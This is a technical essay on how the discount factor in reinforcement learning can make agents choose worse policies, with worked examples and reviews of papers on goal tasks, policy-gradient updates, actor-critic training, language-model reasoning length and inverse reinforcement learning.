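The mailroom trip is longer than the printer trip, and its reward also comes later. Naik and colleagues isolate the difference in reward timing with a two-choice task, in which the agent has a choice in only one state. If it goes left, it receives +1 immediately, and if it goes right, it receives +2 after five steps. Each path then leads back to the starting state.

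Suppose that both loops take five steps, with the +1 on the first step of the left loop and the +2 on the last step of the right loop. The average rewards are 0.2 and 0.4, and the discounted returns are:

left = 1 / (1 − γ⁵)

right = 2γ⁴ / (1 − γ⁵)

The denominators are equal because both loops take the same number of steps. Going right is therefore better when 2γ⁴ > 1, which puts the threshold at about γ = 0.841. This agrees with Naik's lecture, in which the best policy is to go left at γ = 0 and right at γ = 0.9. Below the threshold, the agent earns half of what it could, as the delivery robot does.

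The length of the left loop matters, even though the agent receives its reward before completing it. If that loop took only two steps, going left would earn 0.5 per step and be the better choice under both criteria, whatever the discount factor. With loops of equal length, going left brings the reward sooner but saves no time, because the agent then spends four steps earning nothing on the way back.

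Discounting favours the left loop partly because the agent compares the two loops at the starting state, where the +2 is furthest away. At γ = 0.8, the discounted return from there is 1.49 for going left and 1.22 for going right. But an agent that always goes right has a higher discounted return at every later point in its loop than at the start, reaching 2.97 just before the reward, while one that always goes left drops to 0.61 just after receiving its +1. Averaged over the five positions in each loop, the discounted returns are 1 for left and 2 for right. Naik and colleagues point out that ranking policies by this kind of average, with each state weighted by how often the agent visits it, gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, whatever the discount factor. Q-learning instead chooses the action with the highest value in the current state, and in this task the agent only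 has a choice at the starting state.

The threshold can be much higher than 0.841. If the reward for the left loop were 1.9 instead of 1, going right would still yield more reward per step, but it would have the higher discounted return only for γ above 0.987. In a three-state example by Schwartz, the action that is worse in the long run has the higher discounted return for every γ below about 0.998.

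### Long loops and late rewards

The two tasks seem to show two separate effects, a penalty on longer loops in the delivery task and a penalty on later rewards in the two-choice task. We can check whether they really are separate by moving the reward within a loop. If a loop of n steps pays R on its k-th step, then:

average reward = R/n

discounted return = Rγᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − γⁿ)

The position of the reward, k, does not appear in the average. The length of the loop, n, appears in both formulas because a longer loop means fewer rewards in the same time. A designer who cares about average reward wants the robot to take that into account.

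Now suppose that the delivery robot receives its reward on the first step of each trip and always completes the trip. The mailroom then has the higher discounted return if its reward is more than 1 + γ⁵ times the printer's. This multiple is always below 2, so a mailroom reward of 20 beats a printer reward of 5 at every discount factor. Discounting no longer counts against the mailroom as it did in the original task, where the longer trip also delayed the reward.

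Discounting can even wrongly favour the longer loop if that loop's reward comes early. If the mailroom gives its reward of 8 at the start of the trip, its average reward is 0.8 per step, less than the printer's 1, yet it has the higher discounted return for any γ below about 0.903. The robot collects 8 at once, and discounting gives too little weight to the long trip that follows, during which the robot could have collected more at the printer. Low discount factors therefore favour loops with early rewards, which are often but not always the short ones.

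Both differences are present in the crawling robot. Its three-step gait has a cycle of eight actions instead of six, and its first forward movement comes one action later. We can remove these differences one at a time, starting with the delay. If both gaits produced their first movement on the same action but kept their cycles of eight and six actions, the comparison would depend on the sign of

(1 − γ)² (1 + γ) (1 + γ² − γ⁵)

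Every factor is positive for γ between 0 and 1, so without the delay the three-step gait would rank first at every discount factor. Its longer cycle alone cannot reverse the ranking.

If we keep the delay and give both gaits cycles of eight actions, the three-step gait has the higher discounted return only when γ² + γ³ > 1, which means γ is above about 0.755. The delay alone is enough to reverse the ranking, as in the two-choice task, and it leads the crawler to choose the slower gait. The difference in cycle length raises the threshold from 0.755 to the actual 0.838, because the shorter gait also reaches its next stroke sooner.

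## Paying a small cost forever: goals a discounted planner never reaches

With a low discount factor, the crawler and the delivery robot still did their jobs, but less productively. When an agent incurs penalties in a task it could finish, the same discounting can keep it from ever finishing.

Suppose a dripping tap wastes one euro of water a day, and a repair that stops the drip for good costs C euros. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the agent now looks for the smallest discounted sum instead of the largest. If it never repairs the tap, it pays

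1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.9 this comes to 10, so the agent will pay for a repair that costs 9 euros but refuse one that costs 12. Without discounting, the wasted water costs as much as the 12-euro repair after 12 days, and 365 euros after a year. To end a cost of 1 per step, the agent will pay at most the effective horizon, which is 5 at γ = 0.8 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

One might expect the agent to give in eventually. If it waits n days and then repairs the tap, its discounted cost is

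1/(1−γ) + γⁿ × (C − 1/(1−γ))

For a 12-euro repair at γ = 0.9, the discounted cost of waiting n days and then repairing the tap is 10 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ euros. That is 12 euros for repairing it today, 10.70 for waiting ten days and 10.01 for waiting fifty. Every extra day of delay lowers the total, so the agent plans never to repair the tap. It faces the same choice the next morning and has no reason to change its plan, so it is not procrastinating.

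The refusal would make sense if the building had a one-in-ten chance of being demolished each day, but in an ordinary house the bill grows without limit. The crawler and the delivery robot lost only a fixed fraction of what they could have earned.

### When going in circles costs less than arriving

In many planning problems, each action has a cost until the agent reaches a goal. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give a two-state example in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. In the first state, the agent can stay at a cost of 1 or move to the destination at a cost of 2. The second state is the destination, where there are no further costs. This is the same problem as the tap with a repair price of 2.

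Without discounting, value iteration solves this task. If x is the current estimate of the cost of finishing from the first state, each sweep replaces it with the smaller of 1 + x and 2. Starting from 0, the estimate rises to 1, then stays at 2, so the agent moves to the destination. With γ = 0.4, each sweep takes the smaller of 1 + 0.4x and 2. The estimate goes to 1, 1.4 and 1.56 and settles at about 1.67, which is less than 2, so the agent stays where it is forever. It makes the same choice for any γ below 0.5.

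Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis used their example to show that the undiscounted update is not always a contraction. They proved that value iteration still converges to the correct costs, and that some optimal policy reaches the destination with certainty, under two main conditions. At least one policy must reach the destination with certainty from every state, and every policy that does not must have infinite cost from at least one state.

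Discounting breaks the second condition because it makes the cost of never reaching the goal finite. Hansen (2012) points out in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that this cost can be lower than that of the best policy guaranteed to reach the goal. Discounting became popular partly because it keeps endless sums finite, but in a goal task an infinite sum is useful because it rules out policies that never reach the goal.

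### A robot on a line of six positions

A March 2026 paper on how reinforcement learning relates to classical planning proves a general result of this kind. It assumes a deterministic task with a single goal, where every action has a positive cost except the one that ends the task at the goal. At least one policy must reach the goal at a finite total cost, and at least one other must lead the robot into a cycle. Under these conditions, the optimal discounted policy never reaches the goal for some choice of step costs and discount factor, so its undiscounted cost is infinite.

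The proof compares the discounted cost of repeating a cycle forever with that of the best route to the goal. If one pass through a cycle of N steps has a discounted cost of c, repeating it forever costs c/(1−γᴺ), which is finite. When the costs and the discount factor make this total smaller than the cost of the best route, no policy that reaches the goal can be optimal.

This result shows that the failure can happen, but not how often ordinary step costs cause it. Still, as the tap example shows, it is easy to construct a case for any γ below 1 by making every action cost 1 except the last step into the goal, which costs more than 1/(1−γ).

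The paper's own example spreads the cost of reaching the goal over several moves. A robot starts at position 0 on a line numbered 0 to 5, and its goal is position 5. Each action moves it one position left or right, except that moving left at position 0 leaves it where it is. An action at position x costs x + 1, so the five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 15 in total. If the robot keeps trying to move left at position 0, it incurs a cost of 1 per action forever.

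The discounted costs are:

walking to the goal = 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴

staying at position 0 = 1/(1−γ)

According to the paper, the planner misses the goal when the second cost is smaller than the first. Solving for γ gives a threshold of about 0.916.

| Discount factor | Walking to the goal | Staying at position 0 | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 2 | stay |
| 0.8 | 8.62 | 5 | stay |
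| 0.9 | 11.43 | 10 | stay |
| 0.95 | 13.11 | 20 | walk |
| 0.99 | 14.60 | 100 | walk |

At γ = 0.9, the robot stays put even though the goal is only five steps away, within the effective horizon of ten steps. Over the first five actions, walking has a discounted cost 7.33 higher than staying. Walking then avoids all costs from the sixth action onwards, but after discounting these add up to only 5.90.

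Whether the robot reaches the goal also depends on where it starts. At γ = 0.9, a robot placed at position 2, 3 or 4 walks to the goal. One placed at position 1 turns back, because the discounted cost is 11.59 for walking on and 11 for returning to position 0 and staying there. A designer who tested this robot only from the right half of the line would see it reach the goal every time.

### Choosing the discount factor more carefully

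The designer could avoid this failure by choosing a higher discount factor. On this line, anything above 0.916 works. A safe value exists for any fixed, finite task of this kind, because as γ approaches 1, the discounted cost of never arriving grows without limit, while the cost of the best route to the goal does not.

The 2026 paper acknowledges this reply but rejects it as a general solution, because choosing γ is a heuristic. It compares discounting to potential functions in motion planning, which steer a robot downhill on an artificial landscape whose lowest point is the goal. The robot can get stuck in a dip elsewhere, and a designer can reshape the landscape to remove that dip without knowing whether others remain. Moving γ towards 1 in the hope that the planner will then pursue the goal has the same weakness.

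The comparison is fair when the designer doesn't know the task well. To be sure γ is high enough, the designer needs some idea of the cost of reaching the goal, which the planner is usually supposed to work out. A value of γ that works can also stop working when the task gets larger, as with the crawler's grid. If the line has ten steps to the goal instead of five and the costs keep rising in the same way, the threshold rises from 0.916 to about 0.979. A robot with γ = 0.95 would reach the goal on the five-step line but never leave the start of the ten-step line.

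The paper recommends omitting the discount factor and using "truecost", its term for costs that correspond to money or to physical quantities such as time and energy. The total cost then stays finite because an action ends the task at the goal. This agrees with the *Infinite-Horizon Problems* section of LaValle's planning textbook, which introduces discounted cost and average cost as models for problems with no termination condition.

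In some of the paper's simulations, Q-learning worked without discounting, but its other parameters needed careful tuning. These simulations used undiscounted costs and a termination action on grids where the robot's moves sometimes went wrong. On two grids where 0.1 per cent of moves went wrong, the estimated cost from the starting position converged in every run, whatever the balance between exploring and exploiting. When 1 per cent went wrong, the estimate never converged under some combinations of settings.

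Another remedy keeps the discount factor but requires the agent to reach the goal. In *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021), the aim is to find a policy with the lowest discounted cost among those most likely to reach the target states. For the tap, this works if the agent must follow a fixed rule that depends only on the state, because the only such rule that ever repairs the tap repairs it today. An agent that could also count days would meet the requirement by scheduling the repair for the very distant future.

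The paper also considers a repeating version of goal tasks, in which the robot returns to its start each time it reaches the goal and the designer minimises average cost. This removes the discount factor, but in a repeating task it does not by itself make the goal worth reaching. On the six-position line, the robot would still stay at position 0, because staying costs 1 per step, which is less than the average cost of the round trip. The paper's remedy is to add a bonus for each arrival. If the return to the start takes one step, the bonus has to exceed 9 for the trip to be better than staying.

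### A controller that makes a stable system unstable

Control engineers have found a related failure in the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method for steering a system towards a target state. The cost at each step is a weighted sum of the squared distance from the target and the squared control effort. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two state variables in which the optimal discounted controller is unstable for γ between 0.02 and 0.12, so the system moves further and further from its target.

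The discounted cost is still finite, which requires only that the state grow by a factor of less than 1/√γ per step. At γ = 0.1, the distance from the target could almost triple at every step and the discounted terms would still shrink, because the squared distance would grow nearly ninefold while discounting divides it by ten.

In this example, the system would settle down if the controller did nothing, as can be checked from its equations. The controller makes it unstable by trying to reduce early costs. When γ is below 0.02, the controller gives the future so little weight that it hardly acts, and the system remains stable. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.05 therefore makes the system unstable, whereas the tap and line examples each have a single threshold above which the problem disappears.

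Few designers would choose a discount factor as low as 0.12, and de Brusse and colleagues cite an earlier result that guarantees stability when γ is close enough to 1. They also note that some problems need a fixed, lower γ, for example so that a learning method can work with less data. For these problems, they construct controllers that must be stable but stay close to the discounted optimum.

### Goal tasks in which any discount factor works

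If every step costs the same and actions have certain outcomes, the failure cannot occur. Let each step cost c. Reaching the goal in n steps then has a discounted cost of

c + cγ + … + cγⁿ⁻¹ = c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

For any γ between 0 and 1, this cost increases with n but stays below c/(1−γ), the cost of never arriving. The shortest route is therefore optimal, and even a very long route is better than none. At γ = 0.5 and a cost of 1 per step, a five-step route costs 1.94, a seven-step route costs 1.98, and never arriving costs 2. If every action on the six-position line cost 1, the robot would walk to the goal at any of these discount factors.

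A fixed penalty per action matters here, unlike in the crawler's task, because reaching the goal ends the penalties. A single reward at the goal, with no penalty per action, also favours the shortest route at every γ between 0 and 1.

The guarantee concerns exact values, and computers round them. At γ = 0.5, the costs of a 100-step route and a 102-step route differ by less than double-precision arithmetic can represent, so a program would treat them as equal. The guarantee also helps only if the designer wants the shortest route. If steps differ in cost, discounting can lead the robot to the goal by the wrong route. For example, three steps costing 1, 1 and 6 have a higher total cost than three steps costing 3, 3 and 1, but a lower discounted cost for any γ below about 0.863.

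When outcomes are random, the guarantee no longer holds, even if every step costs the same. If N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal, minimising the discounted cost means maximising the expected value of γᴺ, where a run that never reaches the goal counts as 0. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) includes a proof that this quantity approaches the probability of ever reaching the goal as γ approaches 1. At lower values of γ, the agent can prefer a fast plan that sometimes fails to a slower one that is more likely to succeed.

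Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which one policy finishes on the second step but succeeds only with probability p, while the others always succeed but finish on the third or fourth. If p is 0.9 and a reliable policy is equally likely to finish on either step, the unreliable policy has the higher discounted return for any γ below about 0.932. They prove that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest probability of success and, among policies that tie on this, the shortest expected length of successful runs.

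They applied this to language models that solve mathematics problems, treating each token of reasoning as a step towards a correct answer. Training with a discounted reward for correctness substantially shortened the models' responses on several benchmarks, while accuracy matched that of models trained without discounting. The designers wanted shorter responses and used discounting to get them. They also report that accuracy begins to fall once responses are shorter than a threshold that depends on the problem.

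## Deep reinforcement learning: trained on one objective, judged on another

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of values. Designers usually discount rewards to make training easier, because a discount factor reduces how far ahead the program has to predict. But when researchers report an agent's performance, they usually add up its undiscounted rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish).

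The score and the discounted return weight the same run very differently. Simulated robots often run for 1,000 steps per episode, and the score counts all of them equally. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63 per cent of the weight in the discounted return from the start of the episode, and the last 500 carry less than 1 per cent.

### Why the score is closer to average reward

The usual score is the total reward per episode, averaged over the last several episodes of training. Dewanto and Gallagher give three arguments that this score is closer to average reward than to the discounted return.

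Over many episodes, the score converges to the expected total reward of a run of limited length. Dividing that total by the length gives the reward per step, which approximates the long-run average.

They also argue that undiscounted totals would measure the discounted return if test episodes had a constant probability, 1 − γ, of ending at each step. But researchers typically fix the episode length in advance, even when they train with a discount.

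Finally, an agent may settle into its long-run pattern well before the episode ends. A walking robot might spend a few dozen steps getting up to speed and the rest in a steady gait. Most of the rewards in the score then come from the same mix of states that determines the average reward.

Ertel's crawler fits this account. In an episode of 1,000 actions, the three-step gait covers 374 units and the two-step gait 332, almost exactly as expected from their average rewards, yet a discount factor of 0.8 favours the two-step gait. A researcher who compared crawlers trained at several discount factors would notice the problem, but one who trained only at 0.8 would have nothing to compare the score of 332 with.

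The arguments are weaker when the agent's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts. Suppose one robot earns 2 per step and falls over after 100 steps, while another earns 1 per step and stays up for 1,000. The undiscounted total ranks the second robot higher, 1,000 to 200, even though it earns less per step.

### How a policy-gradient method learns

Q-learning estimates a value for each action and picks the highest. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. Its neural network takes a state as input and outputs a probability for each action, and these probabilities depend on the network's parameters, θ. In its simplest form, training repeats four steps:

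1. The agent runs an episode, drawing each action at random with the network's probabilities.
2. For every step t, the program adds up the rewards that followed, discounting them from that step onwards: Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …
3. For every step, it works out which small change in θ would most increase the probability of the action that the agent took. In symbols, this direction is ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ).
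4. It multiplies each direction by Gₜ, adds them all up and moves θ a little way along the sum.

Actions that large rewards followed therefore become more likely. The policy gradient theorem gives the correct direction for raising the expected discounted return from the start of the episode, and it contains one more factor:

correct direction = expected sum over t of γᵗ × Gₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The formula discounts twice, once inside Gₜ and once through γᵗ. Suppose an action at step 8 leads to a reward at step 10. Discounted from the start of the episode, that reward has a weight of γ¹⁰. Inside G₈ its weight is γ², because it comes two steps after the action, and multiplying by the outer factor γ⁸ gives γ¹⁰.

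Programmers usually leave out the outer factor. With γ = 0.99, it would give the action at step 500 less than 1 per cent of the weight of the first action, so the agent would learn very little from the second half of the episode, which makes up half of its score. Without the factor, every step counts equally, and γ only limits how far ahead rewards count towards an action's credit.

### Does leaving out γᵗ give average reward?

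Since every step now has equal weight, one might hope that the program maximises average reward after all. In a continuing task this is partly true. As in the two-choice task, discounted returns averaged over the states an agent visits rank policies by average reward:

average reward = (1−γ) × sum over states of (share of time in the state) × (discounted return from the state)

A change of policy can raise this sum by improving the discounted returns, or by making the agent spend more time in states where they are high. The usual update accounts for only the first effect, because a learning agent can't easily estimate how the time it spends in each state would change. Dewanto and Gallagher give the formula for the omitted term, which has a factor of 1−γ, so the update comes close to the gradient of average reward when γ is near 1.

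At lower discount factors, the neglected term can determine which policy the agent learns, so leaving out γᵗ does not correct for a discount factor that is too low. In the two-choice task with five-step loops, the update at the starting state depends on whether 1 is greater than 2γ⁴, as in Q-learning. With γ = 0.8, 2γ⁴ is about 0.82, so the update makes going left more likely whatever the current probabilities are, and the agent settles on the worse loop.

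Philip Thomas showed in 2014 that a variant of the update follows the average-reward gradient when the policy has no influence on how often the agent visits each state, which makes the neglected term zero. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) call this a strong assumption in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. Few interesting tasks satisfy it.

### An update that is not a gradient

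Thomas left open whether the usual update might be the gradient of some other objective. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that in tasks with episodes the update need not be the gradient of any function. This matters because a method that climbs the gradient of a bounded function will, under standard conditions, approach a point where no small change brings a first-order improvement.

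The proof uses the fact that if a direction with two components is the gradient of a smooth function, its θ₁ component must change with θ₂ at the same rate as its θ₂ component changes with θ₁.

The example has at most two decisions. At the first, action A leads to the second decision and action B ends the episode. At the second, both actions end the episode, and the only reward is +1 for choosing A there. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of choosing A at the first and second decisions, with separate parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and let p₁′ and p₂′ be their derivatives with respect to those parameters. The expected return is p₁p₂ without discounting and γp₁p₂ with a discount factor γ.

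| Direction | Component for θ₁ | Component for θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the discounted return | γp₁′p₂ | γp₁p₂′ |
| Gradient of the undiscounted return | p₁′p₂ | p₁p₂′ |
| Usual update, without γᵗ | γp₁′p₂ | p₁p₂′ |

The update takes one component from each objective's gradient. The derivative of its θ₁ component with respect to θ₂ is γp₁′p₂′, while the derivative of its θ₂ component with respect to θ₁ is p₁′p₂′. These differ for every γ below 1, so the update is not the gradient of any function.

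The mixture is harmless here because both components are always positive, so the agent learns to choose A twice, which is best under either objective. Nota and Thomas also mention that temporal-difference learning, a standard way of training value estimates, generally doesn't follow a gradient but still converges under known conditions. So they next asked where the usual update can lead.

### A task in which the agent learns the worst policy

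The main counterexample has three steps, two actions and a discount factor of 0. A single parameter sets p, the probability of choosing action A, which is the same in every state.

| | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at step 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Reward at step 2 | −2 | +2 |
| Reward at step 3 | +100 | −100 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted return | +99 | −99 |

Choosing A every time is right. It gives +1 rather than −1 if only the first reward counts, and +99 rather than −99 if all three count.

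With γ = 0, the update credits each action only with the reward it earns immediately. At step 1, A earns 2 more than B, which pushes towards A with a strength of 2p(1−p). At step 2, A earns 4 less than B, which pushes towards B with a strength of 4p(1−p). The large reward at step 3 depends on the choice at step 2, not on the action at step 3, so step 3 produces no push. The sum is −2p(1−p), a net push towards B for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

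The probability of choosing A therefore falls towards zero from any starting point. The expected return approaches −1 with discounting and −99 without it, and no policy does worse on either measure. If the program had kept γᵗ, step 2 would have had zero weight, and the agent would have learned to choose A.

A discount factor of 0 is extreme, and with these rewards the failure disappears once γ exceeds 0.01, because the credit for step 2 then includes enough of the final reward. Nota and Thomas state that longer tasks produce similar failures at discount factors of 0.99 or higher, and a longer version of their example confirms this for 0.99. Suppose that 100 steps pass between the first and second decisions, and another 500 before the final reward, with no rewards in between. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 0.51 for always choosing A and −0.51 for always choosing B, but the update still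 drives the agent towards B.

The shared parameter is a more serious restriction. With a separate parameter for each state, the agent in the three-step task would learn A at step 1 and B at step 2. This policy is shortsighted, earning −97 in total, but it is optimal for γ = 0. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Laroche and Tachet that the update without γᵗ can still converge to the optimal discounted policy if the policy is stored as a table and the true values are known. Nota and Thomas defend their example by noting that sharing happens reliably when the agent can't tell some states apart or uses an approximation such as a neural network. A network uses the same parameters in every state but can usually still respond differently to different states, so the example shows that this failure is possible but not that it is common.

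Few researchers had discussed the risk. Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular code library, along with the papers that introduced them. All eight algorithms left out γᵗ, and only one of the papers acknowledged this. Two papers made false claims about the gradient, including the 2016 paper on A3C, an algorithm that achieved record results on many Atari games. In a revision of October 2026, Nota and Thomas say that their proof covers the plain update, computed from fresh episodes with exact values, and doesn't automatically apply to algorithms that reuse old data or add terms to the update, as several of the eight do. They still consider it an open question why methods without γᵗ work so well in practice.

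### Why discounting can raise an undiscounted score

Zhang and colleagues looked for part of the answer in actor-critic algorithms, which train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the discounted return from each state. The program uses these estimates to judge the actor's choices. The discount factor γ can appear both in the critic's estimates and as a factor of γᵗ in the actor's update. Programmers usually set the critic's γ below 1 and leave γᵗ out of the actor's update.

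They tested PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on six simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, and training lasted two million steps. They tuned the learning rate separately for each setting and averaged the results over 30 runs.

In the first scenario, the designer wants the highest undiscounted return, so in theory the critic should also use γ = 1. Among the values tested (0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1), the best was always below 1. Setting γ to 1 usually lowered the score, even though the score was undiscounted.

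The obvious explanation is noise. With γ = 1, the critic learns to predict the sum of all rewards to the end of the episode, and chance affects each one. Discounting shrinks the distant, noisy terms, which biases the prediction but lets the critic learn it from less data.

To test whether noise was the only cause, Zhang and colleagues trained the critic on a less noisy target, the next reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state. With γ = 1, this improved the results for four of the six robots, but values of γ below 1 still did better.

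They then reduced the noise further by resetting the simulator to the same state, trying several actions and averaging the outcomes. If the critic's estimates were accurate, this could only help. The extra samples mostly helped or did no harm with γ = 0.99, but they made the results significantly worse on four of the six tasks with γ = 1. These samples led to states on which the critic had never trained, which suggests that a critic with γ = 1 generalises less well to unfamiliar states.

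A further experiment dropped discounting and varied the horizon directly. The critic predicted the undiscounted reward over the next H steps, with H between 16 and 1,024. In one version, the network learned to predict only horizons up to H, and the best H was usually below 1,024. In the other, the network always learned all 1,024 horizons, and the program read off the prediction for H. A horizon of 1,024 was then almost always among the best.

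Both versions can use the same short horizon, but it changes what the network has to learn only in the first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that short horizons are easier to represent. The lower layers of a network turn the raw state into features, and features good enough for predicting the next 64 steps may be easier to find than features for predicting the next 1,000. In a small supporting calculation, they generated random features for a chain of 100 states and computed how closely the features could fit the true values. On average, the fit got worse as γ rose, even without noisy samples. They don't claim that a higher γ always makes the features harder to learn.

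For a designer who cares about the undiscounted score, lowering the discount factor has two opposing effects. It moves the training objective away from the score, as with the crawler, but can also make that objective easier to learn. In these experiments, the second effect was stronger for at least some values below 1. That result holds for one algorithm after two million steps, and a better critic or longer training might improve the relative performance of γ = 1. The tests used simulated benchmark tasks, so they are poor evidence of which discount factors engineers now choose for real walking robots.

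### When the designer does want the discounted return

In the second scenario of Zhang and colleagues, the discounted return is the real goal. The correct algorithm then includes γᵗ, and the usual one, which omits it, is biased. They compared the two on the ant and a running "cheetah", each at six discount factors from 0.9 to 0.995, for 12 tasks in total. The biased algorithm did better on 8 of them, even though they scored both by discounted return.

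They suspected that late steps in an episode help the network learn useful features, even when the rewards there hardly count. To test this, they built a version with two policies that shared their lower layers. The acting policy learned with the correct weight of γᵗ, and an auxiliary policy, which never controlled the robot, learned with the remaining weight of 1−γᵗ. The extra weight on late steps could then affect the robot's behaviour only through the shared features. On five of the eight tasks, this version roughly matched the biased algorithm by the end of training. On the other three, all with the ant at low discount factors, the benefit was unclear.

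They also created tasks in which the sign of every reward flipped once γᵗ fell below 0.05, which takes 299 steps at γ = 0.99. The flip barely affects the discounted return, but an update without γᵗ weights late steps as much as early ones. On 10 of the 12 flipped tasks, the biased algorithm did much worse than both the correct one and the version with two policies.

The usual update therefore works well if the late part of an episode requires much the same behaviour as the early part, as it does for a steady gait but not in the flipped tasks. In Nota and Thomas's counterexample, too, what the agent learns at a later step worsens its behaviour at an earlier one.

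### Recent work and language models

*Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) describes how the mismatch arises from ordinary data collection. If a program stores the states its agent visits, then with enough data each state appears in proportion to how often the agent visited it, with early and late visits counting equally. An update that averages over these stored states therefore doesn't discount them by when they were visited, although the values it uses are discounted.

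In language-model training, the objective can match the score. The undiscounted training that Ayoub and colleagues used for comparison rewards a correct answer equally however many tokens it takes, as does a score based on accuracy. Their comparison doesn't show how common discounted or undiscounted training is. With a discount of γ = 0.999 per token, a correct answer would be worth 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.14 after 2,000. The discounted objective would then rank a 1,000-token response that is right 40 per cent of the time above a 2,000-token response that is always right.

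## Inferring a goal from behaviour with the wrong discount factor

In the cases so far, a designer wrote down a reward and an agent learned how to act. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer instead watches a demonstrator act and infers the reward behind the behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced the method in 2000, and it is useful when people can do a task but can't easily write down what makes a performance good. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off time, distance, safety and scenery.

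The observer starts with a record of the demonstrator's states and actions, and a model of how actions change the state. The observer also has to assume how the demonstrator chooses actions. The simplest assumption is that it always takes the best one, and a common alternative is that it takes better ones more often. In both cases, the ranking of actions depends on the discount factor. The observer then searches for a reward that would make the recorded behaviour optimal, or as probable as possible.

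Many methods fix the discount factor before searching for a reward, as Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. If the demonstrator's discount factor is different, the observer has to change the inferred reward to explain the behaviour.

### What an observer would conclude from the crawler

Suppose Ertel's crawler has a discount factor of 0.9 and therefore uses the three-step gait. An observer assumes γ = 0.8, which is below the threshold of 0.838 and should produce the two-step gait. For simplicity, the observer knows every reward except x, the reward for the pull that starts in the rightmost column. The true value of x is 1, and the two-step gait leaves out this pull. This example is a calculation from Ertel's model, not a published experiment.

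The three-step gait makes sense to the observer only if its discounted return is at least as high as that of the two-step gait:

γ⁶(x + γ + γ²) / (1 − γ⁸) ≥ γ⁵(1 + γ) / (1 − γ⁶)

Solving for x gives:

x ≥ (1 + γ) / (γ + γ³ + γ⁵)

At γ = 0.8, the right-hand side is 1.8/1.64, or about 1.10, so the observer must conclude that the first unit of forward movement in each stroke is worth at least about 10 per cent more than the others.

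There is also an upper limit on x, which is 2.51 at γ = 0.8. Above this limit, the crawler would do better to keep its arm on the ground and rock, getting −1 for each push back and x for each pull forward.

| Observer's assumption | Values of x that fit the three-step gait | Includes the true value of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.7 | 1.40 to 2.93 | no |
| γ = 0.8 | 1.10 to 2.51 | no |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.86 to 2.21 | yes |
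| Average reward | 0.67 to 2.00 | yes |

Even with the correct discount factor, the observer can only narrow x to a range. If the observer assumes 0.8 or 0.7, the inferred range excludes the true value. Watching the crawler for longer wouldn't help, because it would only repeat the same gait.

The mistake does no harm on the original robot, because a learner that receives the reward of 1.10 will reproduce the three-step gait whether it uses γ = 0.8 or maximises average reward. But people usually infer a reward, instead of copying the behaviour, because they want to use the reward in new circumstances.

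Suppose wear makes the arm stick on its way to the last column, so that a three-step cycle takes 9.2 actions on average instead of 8. The three-step gait now covers 0.326 units per action. The two-step gait never uses the last column and still covers 0.333, so the robot should switch to it. With the inferred reward, however, the three-step gait appears to earn 3.10/9.2, or 0.337, per action. A learner that maximises average reward will therefore keep the three-step gait and crawl 2 per cent slower than it could.

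A larger error in the assumed discount factor can slow the robot more. An observer who assumed 0.7 would infer a value of at least 1.40. With that value, the robot would keep using the long stroke even if the worn joint added two actions to every cycle, which would make the long stroke 10 per cent slower than the two-step gait.

### Why a wrong discount factor has no general guarantee

Skalse and Abate (2023) asked in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* which wrong assumptions about a demonstrator are harmless. They call an assumed model of behaviour robust to an error if an observer who makes that error still learns a reward equivalent to the true one, whatever the true reward is. They assume the observer has unlimited data, which rules out sampling error.

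They use two definitions of equivalence. In the weaker one, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

Some errors are harmless even by the stricter definition. In a common model, Boltzmann rationality, the demonstrator's probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value. An observer who uses this model can be wrong about how noisy the choices are and still learn an equivalent reward.

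A wrong discount factor fails even the weaker test. Skalse and Abate prove this for every task in which actions affect what happens next, and for all three standard models of behaviour: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and a related model that rewards randomness in choosing actions.

The proof uses potential shaping, a way of changing a reward without changing the behaviour it produces. In the simplest case, we pick one state, add γX to the reward whenever the agent enters it, and subtract X when the agent leaves on the next step. The subtraction comes one step later, so its discounted value at the moment of entry is γX, which exactly cancels the addition.

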